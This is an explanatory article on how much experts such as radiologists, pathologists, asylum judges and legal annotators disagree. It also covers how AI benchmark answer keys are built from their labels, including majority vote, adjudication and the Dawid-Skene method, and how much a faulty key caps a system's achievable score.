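Radiologists' agreement varies by a similar amount from one finding to another. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), their kappa was 0.81 for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and 0.48 for airspace opacity, a hazy patch where the lung should look dark. Agreement on psychiatric diagnoses varies even more. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of 23 diagnoses in the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.79 for the more reliable diagnoses and below 0.20 for the least reliable. It was 0.28 for major depression, even though the manual lists explicit criteria.

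Agreement can be lower still when experts have to find the problems themselves. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed reports on chest X-rays and marked sentences that needed correcting and anything missing. They flagged 369 problems in the AI-written reports, but 295 of these (80%) were each flagged by only one radiologist. Some may be problems that the other two missed but would have readily accepted if someone had pointed them out. Others may be differences in style, which the researchers say are common in radiologists' reports.

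### Asylum decisions

Two judges rarely decide the same case, so researchers can't simply count how often they agree. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) overcomes this problem for asylum claims in the United States. Applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country. Many apply first to an asylum officer, who can grant asylum or refer the case to an immigration court, where a judge hears it from the beginning. The study covers 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges.

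In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Asylum offices assign cases at random, and immigration courts distribute nearly all of theirs without regard to merit, so over many cases, two judges in the same building should receive claims of about the same strength. The gap is therefore evidence that the judges differ, not just the applicants.

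Comparisons between cities don't have this protection, because applicants were not randomly assigned to cities. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine claims, but they could not rule it out by random assignment. Chance is a smaller concern when each judge decides many cases. In Los Angeles, one judge granted asylum to 9% of 117 Chinese applicants and another to 81% of 118, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

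Grant rates also limit how often two judges could agree. Suppose the two Miami judges had decided the same 100 Colombian cases at their usual rates. One would have granted 5 and the other 88, so they would have reached opposite decisions in at least 83 cases and agreed in at most 17.

A wide spread in grant rates proves that judges disagree, but the method can miss disagreement when the rates are similar. If two judges each granted asylum to 40 of the same 100 applicants but chose entirely different people, they would disagree on 80 cases despite having identical grant rates.

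Officers' grant rates varied much less in some asylum offices than in others. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues looked only at applicants from countries that produce many successful claims, and counted an officer as an outlier if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office's average. In the office they call Region D, 1 of 64 officers was an outlier, compared with 27 of 53 in Region H.

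This measure exaggerates the contrast. Region D granted 62% of these claims on average, so an officer there could grant anywhere from 31% to 93% without being an outlier. Region H averaged 26%, which left a range of only 13% to 39%. But the averages don't explain the whole contrast, since Regions A and G had similar averages, 35% and 38%, yet the share of outliers was 6% in Region A and 35% in Region G.

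Asylum judges also have to decide whether the applicant is telling the truth, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected people to differ more on that than on the legal question. Judges influence the evidence too, because about a third of applicants in immigration court have no lawyer and the judge has to question them to build up the facts. Two judges who heard the same person might therefore end up with different evidence, which can't happen when two pathologists read the same slide.

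Ramji-Nogales and colleagues caution that a judge whose asylum grant rate is far from the average isn't necessarily wrong, because the other judges may be deciding badly. Whether a court's decision can make an answer correct is a separate question.

### Lawyers labelling legal texts

Developers of legal AI systems also need labels, and they usually publish only the final ones. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) reviewed how the makers of legal datasets deal with disagreement between annotators, the people who supply the labels. In every dataset he analysed, the makers had removed all trace of it. The accompanying publications often said little about how the makers had derived the final labels from the original ones. Users of these datasets therefore can't tell a unanimous label from one chosen by a single-vote majority.

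*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) reports that Braun examined 29 publications and found an average kappa of 0.76 for pairs of annotators. The average alpha was 0.68, and no publication exceeded 0.78. These averages probably overstate agreement in the field. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), citing Braun, notes that many studies use only one annotator or don't report agreement at all.

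Agreement was much lower in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a study of French court decisions. Two of the paper's authors, both trained in French civil law, read passages from the decisions and judged whether the court had applied a given article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of roughly 1,000 pairs of passage and article, with a kappa of 0.33. Another author with the same training decided the 339 pairs on which they disagreed.

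The paper links these disputes to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between a legal concept's core of clear cases and a "penumbra" where its application is uncertain. On this view, some of the 339 may have no answer that every competent lawyer would accept. The third author chose a label for each one, but another lawyer might have chosen differently.

In the study of EU legislation, eight third-year law students labelled parts of 200 legal provisions, with two or three students on each kind of label. They agreed closely on which words refer to another law, with a kappa of 0.91. They agreed less on which words state an exception to a rule, with a kappa of 0.61.

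The researchers then showed the students where they had disagreed, but not what the others had marked, and let them revise their labels. Kappa for exceptions rose from 0.61 to 0.79, which suggests that many of those disagreements were slips. Revision did not improve agreement on the part of a rule that gives the consequence of meeting a condition, where kappa went from 0.59 to 0.57.

These students went through more than ten rounds of training. The researchers revised the written guidelines after each round and ended the training only when different readings of the guidelines no longer caused disagreements. *Mining Legal Arguments* also relied on training. Its research assistants reached a kappa of 0.65 on whether a court's reasoning was formalistic, a question that seems subjective. Lawyers who had never read the guidelines might agree less.

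*LEXam* (2025) tests AI systems on questions from 340 law exams. Three legal experts independently marked 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Their marks had a correlation of 0.70, which the paper describes as strong consistency, but differed by almost two points on average. Correlation only measures whether marks rise and fall together, so someone who always gives two points less than a colleague correlates perfectly with them without ever giving the same mark. A version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily was 0.49.

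Lawyers can also disagree with the answer key. A lawyer reviewed a sample of the generated questions in *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a set of questions on Portuguese law, and found that 12.1% had a wrong answer in the key. The paper also estimates that 14.8% were ambiguous. Because only one lawyer did the review, the 12.1% includes any mistakes that lawyer made.

### Why these figures don't form a ranking

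It would be convenient to put all these numbers in a list and read off which profession agrees most. The order would depend on the measure. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked the labels that an AI model had given to 80 health queries, scoring each label from 1 to 5 for how reasonable it was. Here is their agreement next to that of four groups already described, in order of raw agreement:

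| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* | Whether a court had implicitly applied an article | 66.6% | 0.33 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a response met a criterion | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters* | Whether a written answer was correct | 84% | 0.61 |
| *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* | How reasonable an AI model's label was | 83–87% | 0.00–0.18 |
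| *Deciphering disagreement* | Which passages state a prohibition | 95% | 0.49 |

The two physicians in *The Validity Gap* rank near the top on raw agreement and last on kappa. Both rated almost every label highly, with average scores above 4.8 out of 5, so they would have agreed most of the time by chance. The 95% agreement on prohibitions needs similar caution, because most of it comes from the about 200 passages that none of the three students marked. The students marked 14, 9 and 8 passages as prohibitions.

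Kappa can also understate agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored an AI model's summaries of court judgments. The paper calls kappa unstable when most items get the same rating. With so few low scores, changing one or two ratings can shift kappa a lot, so a value near zero in such a study doesn't mean the experts were guessing.

Agreement also depends on the number of categories. On the aspect of the summaries where they agreed least, the annotators in *From Judgments to Issues* gave identical scores on a five-point scale 64% of the time. If scores one point apart count as agreement, the figure was at least 89% on every aspect. The breast pathologists' four categories combine 14 diagnoses. Two pathologists who choose different diagnoses within one category count as agreeing, so merging diagnoses cannot lower the agreement rate.

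The cases researchers select also affect agreement. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports 90% agreement among three legal analysts on whether a cited case supports the point it is cited for. That figure covers only the 10 citations that all three had reviewed, so one more disagreement would have lowered it to 80%. The researchers had also deliberately corrupted many of the bad citations, and these may be easier to recognise than a real lawyer's poor choice of precedent.

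*Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) compared the original diagnoses of 610 breast specimens with a specialist's review. Other doctors had sent all of the specimens to the specialist's laboratory for consultation or a second opinion. People are more likely to ask for a second opinion when they are unsure, so the sample probably contained a larger share of difficult cases than routine work does.

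Comparing easier and harder material within one study avoids some of these problems, because the experts and the measure stay the same. *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025) did this with translations of Swiss legal texts. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.56 when they scored translations of laws and 0.41 for headnotes, which summarise court decisions. The researchers suggest that headnotes are longer and leave more room for interpretation, so annotators may notice different details or weigh them differently.

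Even studies of the same disease may not be comparable. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites a review of 12 studies of how pathologists grade DCIS, covering 165 pathologists and 1,301 cases. Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, but the studies examined different features of the tissue, and the authors warn against comparing them directly.

Agreement sometimes depends on whether experts are working within their own specialty. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians judged which of two simulated patients seemed more realistic in each of 41 scenarios. Kappa was slightly below zero. One physician, a specialist in digestive diseases, had called 22 of the pairs "comparable", mostly in scenarios outside that specialty. Agreement rose sharply when those 22 were excluded. The researchers conclude that the specialist lacked confidence outside that field and did not actually disagree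 with the others. That may be right, but removing every scenario in which one physician declined to choose would probably have raised agreement whatever the reason for declining.

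## What counts as the correct answer when experts disagree?

Suppose three radiologists look at a scan of a nine-millimetre lung nodule. Two recommend a biopsy, and the third would wait three months and scan again. A researcher who wants to use this case in a test has to turn their three labels into an entry in an answer key. Researchers have several rules for doing this, and "correct" means something different under each one:

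| Rule | The correct answer is | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Question writer's key | What the writer intended | Any mistake by the writer that no checker catches |
| Agreed items only | What every expert said | Mistakes that all the experts made |
| Majority vote | What most experts said | Mistakes that most of the experts made |
| Adjudication | What a panel settles on, or what a senior expert rules | The panel's or senior expert's mistakes, and mistakes on items that never reach them |
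| Statistical model of reliability | The most probable answer, given each expert's estimated error rates | Shared mistakes, because agreement makes experts look accurate |
| Later outcome | What a biopsy or follow-up shows | Misread results |
| Authority | What a court or official body decided | That body's mistakes |
| Distribution | The share of experts behind each answer | Slips, which count as if they were considered opinions |

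GPQA uses the question writer's answer as the key, and its Diamond subset mostly keeps questions on which other experts chose that answer. Neither rule requires anyone to decide who is right when experts disagree.

Researchers don't always report how they made an answer key. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing AI systems that read images of the eye. One person labelled each image in 17% of the datasets, two people did in 26%, and three or more did in 25%. For the remaining third, the researchers did not report how many people labelled each image. When graders disagreed, some teams discussed the label, some voted and others asked a senior clinician.

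### Majority vote and adjudication

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion as ways to decide the grade of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). Three retina specialists graded each photograph separately, then discussed each disagreement until they settled on one grade.

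The discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 usable photographs (6%), and 97 of those changes were to a more severe grade. Of the 125 photographs the panel eventually graded as mild, the majority had called 58 healthy. The majority had caught 88% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, while the individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82%.

Many early signs of the disease are easy to overlook, such as a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. If two of three specialists miss it, the one who saw it is outvoted, but in a discussion that specialist can point it out. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and their majority grade differed from the panel's on 193 of them. Missed microaneurysms explained 36% of these differences, and marks such as dust on the lens explained another 20%.

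Some of the panel's changes did more than correct slips. The specialists found the grading scale unclear on some points, such as whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages shows moderate or severe disease. They agreed on sharper definitions during the discussion, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are. The "correct" grade for photographs affected by these points depends partly on the panel's definitions, so an ophthalmologist who reasonably applied the published scale could disagree with the key.

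The comparison's design also favours adjudication, because Krause and colleagues judged the vote against the panel's own grades. They had no independent evidence, such as later loss of sight, that the panel was right. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* offers a partial check. Four panels settled disagreements through an online tool, and their grades agreed with those from the baseline procedure, with weighted kappas (which give partial credit for near misses) of 0.92 to 0.96. This suggests that adjudicated grades are reproducible, although specialists with similar training could still make the same mistake.

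The choice of answer key also affected how much a newer AI model seemed to improve on an earlier one. Krause and colleagues measured performance with AUC, here the chance that a model ranks a random photograph with moderate or worse disease above a random one without it. An earlier Google model scored 0.952 against the majority's grades and 0.942 against the panel's. A newer model scored 0.986 against both, so the improvement was 0.034 against the majority's grades and 0.044 against the panel's.

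Discussing every case takes a lot of experts' time, so many teams ask a senior expert to settle only the disputed ones. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two optometrists graded each patient and a retina specialist ruled when they disagreed. The specialist did not review cases where the optometrists agreed, so if both missed the same microaneurysm, the error would have gone uncorrected.

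*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* has a more serious version of this problem. The study compared an AI system with human graders. For photographs that had not gone to adjudication, the researchers accepted any grade on which the system and the human grader agreed, so any mistake they shared counted as correct for both.

A senior expert's rulings may also favour one grader. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, the final key agreed more closely with the second grader (kappa 0.84) than with the first (0.66). We can't tell from the kappas alone whether the second grader was better or whoever settled the disputes tended to side with that grader.

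### Estimating each expert's reliability

A majority vote counts every expert equally, even if one is much more careful than the others. Weighting the experts by accuracy would help, but measuring their accuracy seems to require the answer key the researchers are trying to make. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records that needs no answer key. It estimates the answers, uses them to estimate each expert's error rates, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats.

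Here is a small example with three experts and five cases:

| Case | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | diseased | diseased | diseased | diseased |
| 2 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 3 | diseased | diseased | healthy | diseased |
| 4 | diseased | healthy | diseased | diseased |
| 5 | diseased | healthy | healthy | healthy |

A simple way to make the first estimate is to treat each case's share of "diseased" votes as its probability of disease. This gives 1, 0, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 for the five cases, which add up to 8/3, or about 2.67 diseased cases and 2.33 healthy ones.

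This step estimates each expert's error rates. Expert B said "diseased" on cases 1 and 3. Those cases contain 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 of the estimated 8/3 diseased cases, so B detects (5/3) ÷ (8/3) = 5/8 of the disease. They also contain 1/3 of a healthy case, out of an estimated 7/3, so B's false-alarm rate is (1/3) ÷ (7/3) = 1/7. Expert C's rates are the same. Expert A detects all the disease but has a false-alarm rate of 4/7.

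**Estimate the answers again.** The method now multiplies the estimated share of cases that are diseased (8/15) or healthy (7/15) by the chance that each expert would have given the label they did. For case 5, where only A said "diseased", this gives:

diseased: 8/15 × 1 × 3/8 × 3/8 = 0.075

healthy: 7/15 × 4/7 × 6/7 × 6/7 = 0.196

probability of disease = 0.075 ÷ (0.075 + 0.196) = 0.28

The method then repeats these steps. After one round, the probability that case 5 is diseased has fallen from 33% to 28%, which favours the majority. But the probabilities for cases 3 and 4 have risen from 67% to 79%, and they keep rising. This makes it clearer that B and C each missed a diseased case, so their "healthy" votes on case 5 count for less. The probability for case 5 starts to climb and passes 50% in the sixth round. It takes roughly thirty more rounds to pass 90%, which fits Dawid and Skene's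 description of their method as "slow but sure". The method eventually overrules the majority and settles on "diseased" for case 5, with estimates that A never makes a mistake and that B and C each miss half of the diseased cases.

The retina specialists in Krause's study had a similar pattern of errors. Each missed roughly a quarter of the moderate or worse disease but gave false alarms on only about 1% of the other photographs. If their errors were independent, one "diseased" vote against two "healthy" votes would multiply the odds of disease by almost five:

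(0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8

A majority vote would treat the same three labels as a reason to call the photograph healthy.

Five cases are far too few to show that A is perfect. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the method often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their version starts from a mild assumption that experts are right about 60% of the time. With so little data, the starting assumptions decide the answer, and adding their defaults to the example makes case 5 level off at about 38% and stay "healthy".

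*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the method also assumes experts' errors are independent given the true answer. If A and B had learned from the same teacher to mistake a harmless pattern for disease, the method would treat their agreement as evidence that both were accurate and lower its estimate of C's accuracy for disagreeing with them.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, object that the method ignores how hard each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative called GLAD, which estimates an expert's chance of being right from the expert's ability and the item's easiness:

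chance of a correct label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

An expert with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1.

Researchers still use Dawid and Skene's approach, including on AI systems. *BayesPath* (2026) adapted it for a model that labels each slide of human tissue several times. Without using the true labels, the method identified the model's main errors, such as labeling heart tissue as muscle.

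### Biopsies and courts

An answer key based on later outcomes still depends on expert opinion. If a patient has a biopsy, a pathologist has to read the tissue to decide whether the nodule was cancer, and pathologists often disagree about borderline tissue such as atypia. Patients who never have a biopsy have no such result, so a key made from biopsies will contain few of the nodules that doctors thought were safe to leave.

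The question an outcome settles may also differ from the one the experts considered. Even if a biopsy finds no cancer, the radiologists may have been right to recommend it given what they knew at the time.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every "ground truth" through choices like these, even when it comes from direct measurement. One of their examples is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, which counted a crater as fresh only if photographs showed the same place before and after the impact. Some recent craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no earlier photograph existed. This is a good reason to distrust the label, but each crater still formed at a particular time, regardless of its label.

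A court's decision can make some answers correct. Once a judge grants an applicant asylum, she has it, and a question about her legal status has one answer unless another court reverses the decision. But the decision doesn't determine whether she would have faced persecution at home. If an answer key used the Miami judges' decisions as the right answers to that question, its answers would depend heavily on which judge each applicant got.

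### One correct answer or several?

Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method both treat experts' labels as imperfect evidence of one hidden answer. On this view, disagreement is noise, and a good rule removes as much of it as possible. Pullin and colleagues add the condition that the item must have a meaningful and well-defined true category.

Critics say researchers often ignore this condition. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and is most closely related to agreement. They want datasets to show the range of reasonable interpretations. A later paper on their method, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), argues that majority voting produces artificial data that hides real ambiguity. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven major venues, call it a fallacy to treat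 human disagreement as technical noise.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, takes a more moderate position. She accepts that a single truth makes sense when people largely agree, such as on whether a photograph contains a bird, but thinks several labels may be plausible for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She distinguishes this variation from errors such as lapses of attention, but acknowledges that telling the two apart is still an open problem.

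Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) ask in *Jury Learning* whose labels an AI system should learn to reproduce. They cite a classifier of toxic comments whose AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.73 when the evaluation properly counts the labels of people outside the majority. They object that a distribution of labels, which might show that 40% of people find a comment toxic, doesn't tell a moderator who those people are or why they disagree.

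"Jury Learning" describes a system that predicts how each person who labelled its training data would judge a new comment. A moderator chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system repeatedly draws such juries and combines their predicted votes. Juries designed by 18 moderators of online communities changed 14% of the classifications. Somebody still has to choose whose opinion counts, but the system makes that choice explicit.

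Much of this evidence comes from language and online comments, so each position is worth testing on the kinds of questions specialists answer.

Tartaric acid has three stereoisomers, meaning different spatial arrangements of the same bonded atoms. The molecule has two centres that can each take two forms, which suggests four stereoisomers, but two of the four combinations are the same molecule. Suppose seven out of ten chemists say there are three and the others hurriedly say four. Those who say four are wrong, and they would probably admit it if someone drew the molecules.

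A distribution works badly as the key here because a model scores better by reproducing the chemists' mistakes. Cross-entropy, a common way to score a model against a distribution, gives a larger penalty the further the model's probabilities are from the experts' shares. When 70% of the chemists are right, a model that gives 99% to the right answer and 1% to the wrong one gets a penalty of −(0.7 × ln 0.99 + 0.3 × ln 0.01) = 1.39, while a model that gives them 70% and 30% gets only 0.61. Aroyo and Welty's claim about truth also looks weakest here, because tartaric acid would still have three stereoisomers if most chemists said four.

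A lung nodule is either cancerous or not, so there is one correct answer, but a scan may not contain enough information to reveal it. A radiologist who wrongly says "cancer" may still have read the scan competently. An answer key with one confident label hides this uncertainty.

The share of experts who choose each label can hide their uncertainty. If ten radiologists each think there is a 60% chance of cancer and have to choose one label, all ten will choose "cancer", even though four in ten such patients don't have cancer if their estimate is right. A better method would be to ask each radiologist for a probability and compare those probabilities with the outcomes of many patients.

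The decision to do a biopsy depends partly on how much risk to accept. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, 2018) describes a disagreement as apparently faultless when both sides have the same evidence, are equally well informed and make no obvious error. Disagreement about a biopsy can fit that description, so an answer key with only one answer would count a difference in priorities as a mistake.

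A law might require landlords to give "reasonable notice" before entering a home. If a landlord gives 12 hours, two lawyers who know all the same facts may still disagree about whether that is enough, because the law doesn't specify how much notice is reasonable. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives a similar example with the word "affordable", for which people may set different thresholds.

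Before a court has ruled on how much notice is reasonable, two lawyers who disagree may both have defensible answers. Some answers, such as ten seconds, are still wrong. If the highest court later requires 24 hours' notice, that becomes the one correct answer to what the law requires, though lawyers can still argue about whether the court chose well.

Neither position works for every question, and the right rule depends on why the experts disagree. Asking them to review their answers can help reveal the reason, as it did with the law students who labelled EU legislation. But if they still disagree, that doesn't prove that both answers are defensible, because a chemist can keep insisting on four stereoisomers and still be wrong.

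### "Reasonable pluralism"

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes how the company Forum AI tries to separate these causes in its expert-labelling programme. Its experts rate AI systems' answers about the news on standards such as political neutrality. When two experts disagree, a senior expert settles the label. If experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, Forum AI treats the standard as possibly ambiguous and revises its definition or rating scale.

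The company also uses the term "reasonable pluralism" for cases where reasonable experts disagree deeply even though the task is clear. It sends these cases to a larger group, which follows the same guidelines. If that group can't agree either, a majority vote decides.

The programme recognises that some questions have several reasonable answers, but still gives each question a single label. In the final key, a label decided by a close vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Working out why experts disagree also takes judgement. Two experts who keep disagreeing about whether an answer is neutral may be reading a vague definition differently, or they may have different ideas of neutrality that no definition would reconcile.

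Experts applying the finished standards reached an alpha of 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on the direction of any political lean. Forum AI's minimum target was 0.67. The company acknowledges that expert consensus isn't objective truth, and that a different, equally qualified panel might produce different labels. It also says a single label can hide meaningful ambiguity, and it plans to mark ambiguous cases so it can test whether an AI system recognises them.

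### What dropping disputed items costs

Researchers can avoid these problems by deleting every item on which experts disagree. The remaining key will contain fewer errors but also fewer hard cases.

Breast biopsies show how large this effect could be. Suppose a researcher starts with 100 invasive cancers and 100 cases of atypia, and keeps only those on which two further pathologists both match the panel. At the match rates in Elmore's study (96% for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia), and if the pathologists' errors are independent, about 92 invasive cancers and 23 cases of atypia will remain, reducing atypia from half of the test to a fifth.

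Suppose an AI system is right on 95% of the invasive cancers and 60% of the atypia cases. Its score would rise from 77.5% on the full set to 88% on the reduced set, even though the system had not improved. The real increase would probably be larger, because the 23 remaining atypia cases are likely to be the clearest ones.

Högberg and colleagues report a similar problem with public MRI scans, where undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. Performance dropped by 47% when researchers applied the model to newly collected scans. Plank cites evidence that removing low-agreement items from training data can also make models perform worse.

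Merging categories hides disputes between experts. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its makers merged these into 5 types and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether someone choosing a landing site needs the lost distinctions.

Another option is to keep the uncertain items and put them in one category. A well-known mushroom dataset groups mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. This rule is sensible for someone collecting food, but a model that correctly classifies one of those mushrooms as edible is marked wrong. Nobody can check how often this happens because the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were of unknown edibility.

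Plank recommends publishing each person's label, and describes research that scores models separately on items with different levels of agreement. HLE-Verified partly does this by keeping its uncertain questions in a separate group. A test of debate could also group disputed cases, such as the lung nodule, separately. If researchers included only cases on which all the radiologists agreed, they would not learn what a weak judge does when two debaters defend answers that specialists also defend.

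## How low a ceiling does a given amount of disagreement set?

Suppose a test contains 1,000 scans of lung nodules, each either cancerous or harmless, and the answer key is wrong about 100 of them. An AI system that classified every nodule correctly would match the key on the other 900 and score 90%. This is the test's ceiling, the highest score a system can reach by being right. In practice nobody knows how many entries are wrong, so researchers estimate the key's accuracy from how often the experts agreed.

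### What a system scores against a faulty key

Take a multiple-choice test with K options per question, a system whose true accuracy is p, and a key whose accuracy is q. The system matches the key when both are right. If the system's errors are independent of the key's, this happens on a share pq of the questions. The system also matches the key when both are wrong in the same way. Both are wrong on (1 − p)(1 − q) of the questions, and if wrong answers spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong options, the two coincide on one in K − 1 of those:

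score = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ÷ (K − 1)

For a perfect system p is 1, so the second term vanishes and the score is q. With four options and a key that is 90% accurate, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.727. Here are some other cases with four options:

| Key's accuracy | Perfect system | 90% accurate | 80% accurate | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 85.7% | 76.3% | 25% |
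| 90% | 90.0% | 81.3% | 72.7% | 25% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 72.7% | 65.3% | 25% |

A faulty key lowers the best systems' scores the most and doesn't lower the score of a system that guesses, so it narrows the gaps between scores. The formula also gives the same score if the accuracies of the system and the key are swapped, which is why 72.7% appears twice. You can't tell from that score alone whether the system is 80% accurate and the key 90%, or the reverse.

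A researcher who knows the key's accuracy can use the formula to estimate a system's true accuracy from its score. If each question has four options and the key is 90% accurate, a score of 85% implies a true accuracy of about 94%. A score of 93% implies an impossible true accuracy of about 103%. In that case, either the key is more accurate than the researcher thought, the system was lucky, or its mistakes match the key's more often than they would by chance.

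The last of these can change a score a great deal. The earlier example of an 80% system and a 90% key assumed that their errors were independent. If the system instead never errs on a question where the key is wrong, they match only on the 70% of questions that both get right. If it repeats every one of the key's mistakes, they match on the 80% both get right and the 10% both get wrong, so it scores 90%, the same as a perfect system. A 90% system that makes exactly the key's mistakes scores 100%, more than the perfect system.

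### What agreement says about accuracy

Suppose two radiologists label the same nodules and agree on 75% of them. Each nodule has one right answer, so where they agree, at best both are right, and where they disagree, at most one is. Out of 100 nodules, they can give at most 2 × 75 + 25 = 175 correct labels between them, or 87.5 each on average. For any agreement rate A:

mean accuracy ≤ (1 + A) ÷ 2

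This needs no assumption about independence or equal skill. It is only an upper limit, though, since experts can agree and still be wrong.

To get an estimate instead of a limit, researchers have to assume something about the errors. The simplest case has two options and two equally skilled experts whose errors are independent. If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

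A = a² + (1 − a)²

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2

An agreement rate of 75% then means that each expert is right 85.4% of the time. The equation's other solution is 14.6%, because two people who are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question also agree most of the time. Researchers rule it out by assuming that experts do better than guessing. With four options, the same agreement rate gives 86.2%, so the number of options matters little here.

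*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a limit between these two results. It assumes only that when one person is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right. This is a natural assumption, since some items are easier than others. Two people who each have accuracy a are then both right on at least a² of the items. They agree at least that often, so a can't exceed √A, where A is their rate of agreement. For 75% agreement, the limit on accuracy is 86.6%, slightly below the 87.5% from simple counting.

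The square root of the agreement rate can be too low a limit on mean accuracy when skills differ. If one person is always right and the other is right half the time, they agree on 50% of items and their mean accuracy is 75%, which exceeds the limit of √0.5, or about 71%. Xu and colleagues therefore also give a looser limit that holds for unequal skills.

The table applies these results to three of the studies of doctors and lawyers, all of which asked for a yes-or-no judgement:

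| What the experts judged | Agreement rate | Highest possible mean accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent | Majority of three, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a French court had implicitly applied an article | 66.6% | 83.3% | 78.8% | 88.4% |
| Whether a HealthBench response met a criterion | 77.5% | 88.8% | 87.1% | 95.4% |
| Whether a written answer to a German clinical question was correct | 84% | 92% | 91.2% | 97.8% |

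These figures depend on every item having one right answer, which is doubtful for some of the French cases. The last column is hypothetical for HealthBench, because only two physicians judged most of its cases.

Putting kappa into any of these formulas would be a mistake. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave test questions one of two labels. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25 because nearly all the questions got the same label. With 89% agreement, mean accuracy can be at most 94.5%. Using 0.25 as the agreement rate would give a limit of 62.5%, which is far too low.

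### What a vote adds

Three experts who are each right 85.4% of the time can produce a much better key by voting. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong on the same item. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.942

An agreement rate of 75% is compatible with a key that is 94% accurate. A perfect system would score 85% against one expert's labels and 94% against the panel's. A system exactly as good as the experts would score 75% against one expert's labels. The agreement rate is therefore closer to the score one more expert would get against another's labels than to a ceiling.

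This gain depends on the radiologists making their mistakes independently. Suppose they have all learned the same mistaken rule, which gives the wrong answer on 10% of the scans, and they make no other mistakes. They agree on every scan, but the key is only 90% accurate. A perfect system scores 90% against this key, and a system that learned the same rule scores 100%. More votes can't help because no radiologist ever dissents.

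Experts on real panels probably share some errors and make others independently. The table compares three ways experts could reach 75% agreement on two-option questions. In the middle column, they all make the same mistake on 10% of questions and err independently on the rest. In the last column, they all answer the easy half correctly and guess at random on the hard half.

| | All errors independent | Same mistake on 10% of items | Coin tosses on the hard half |
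|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of each expert | 85.4% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Majority of three | 94.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Majority of five | 97.5% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Majority of a very large panel | nearly 100% | nearly 90% | 75.0% |

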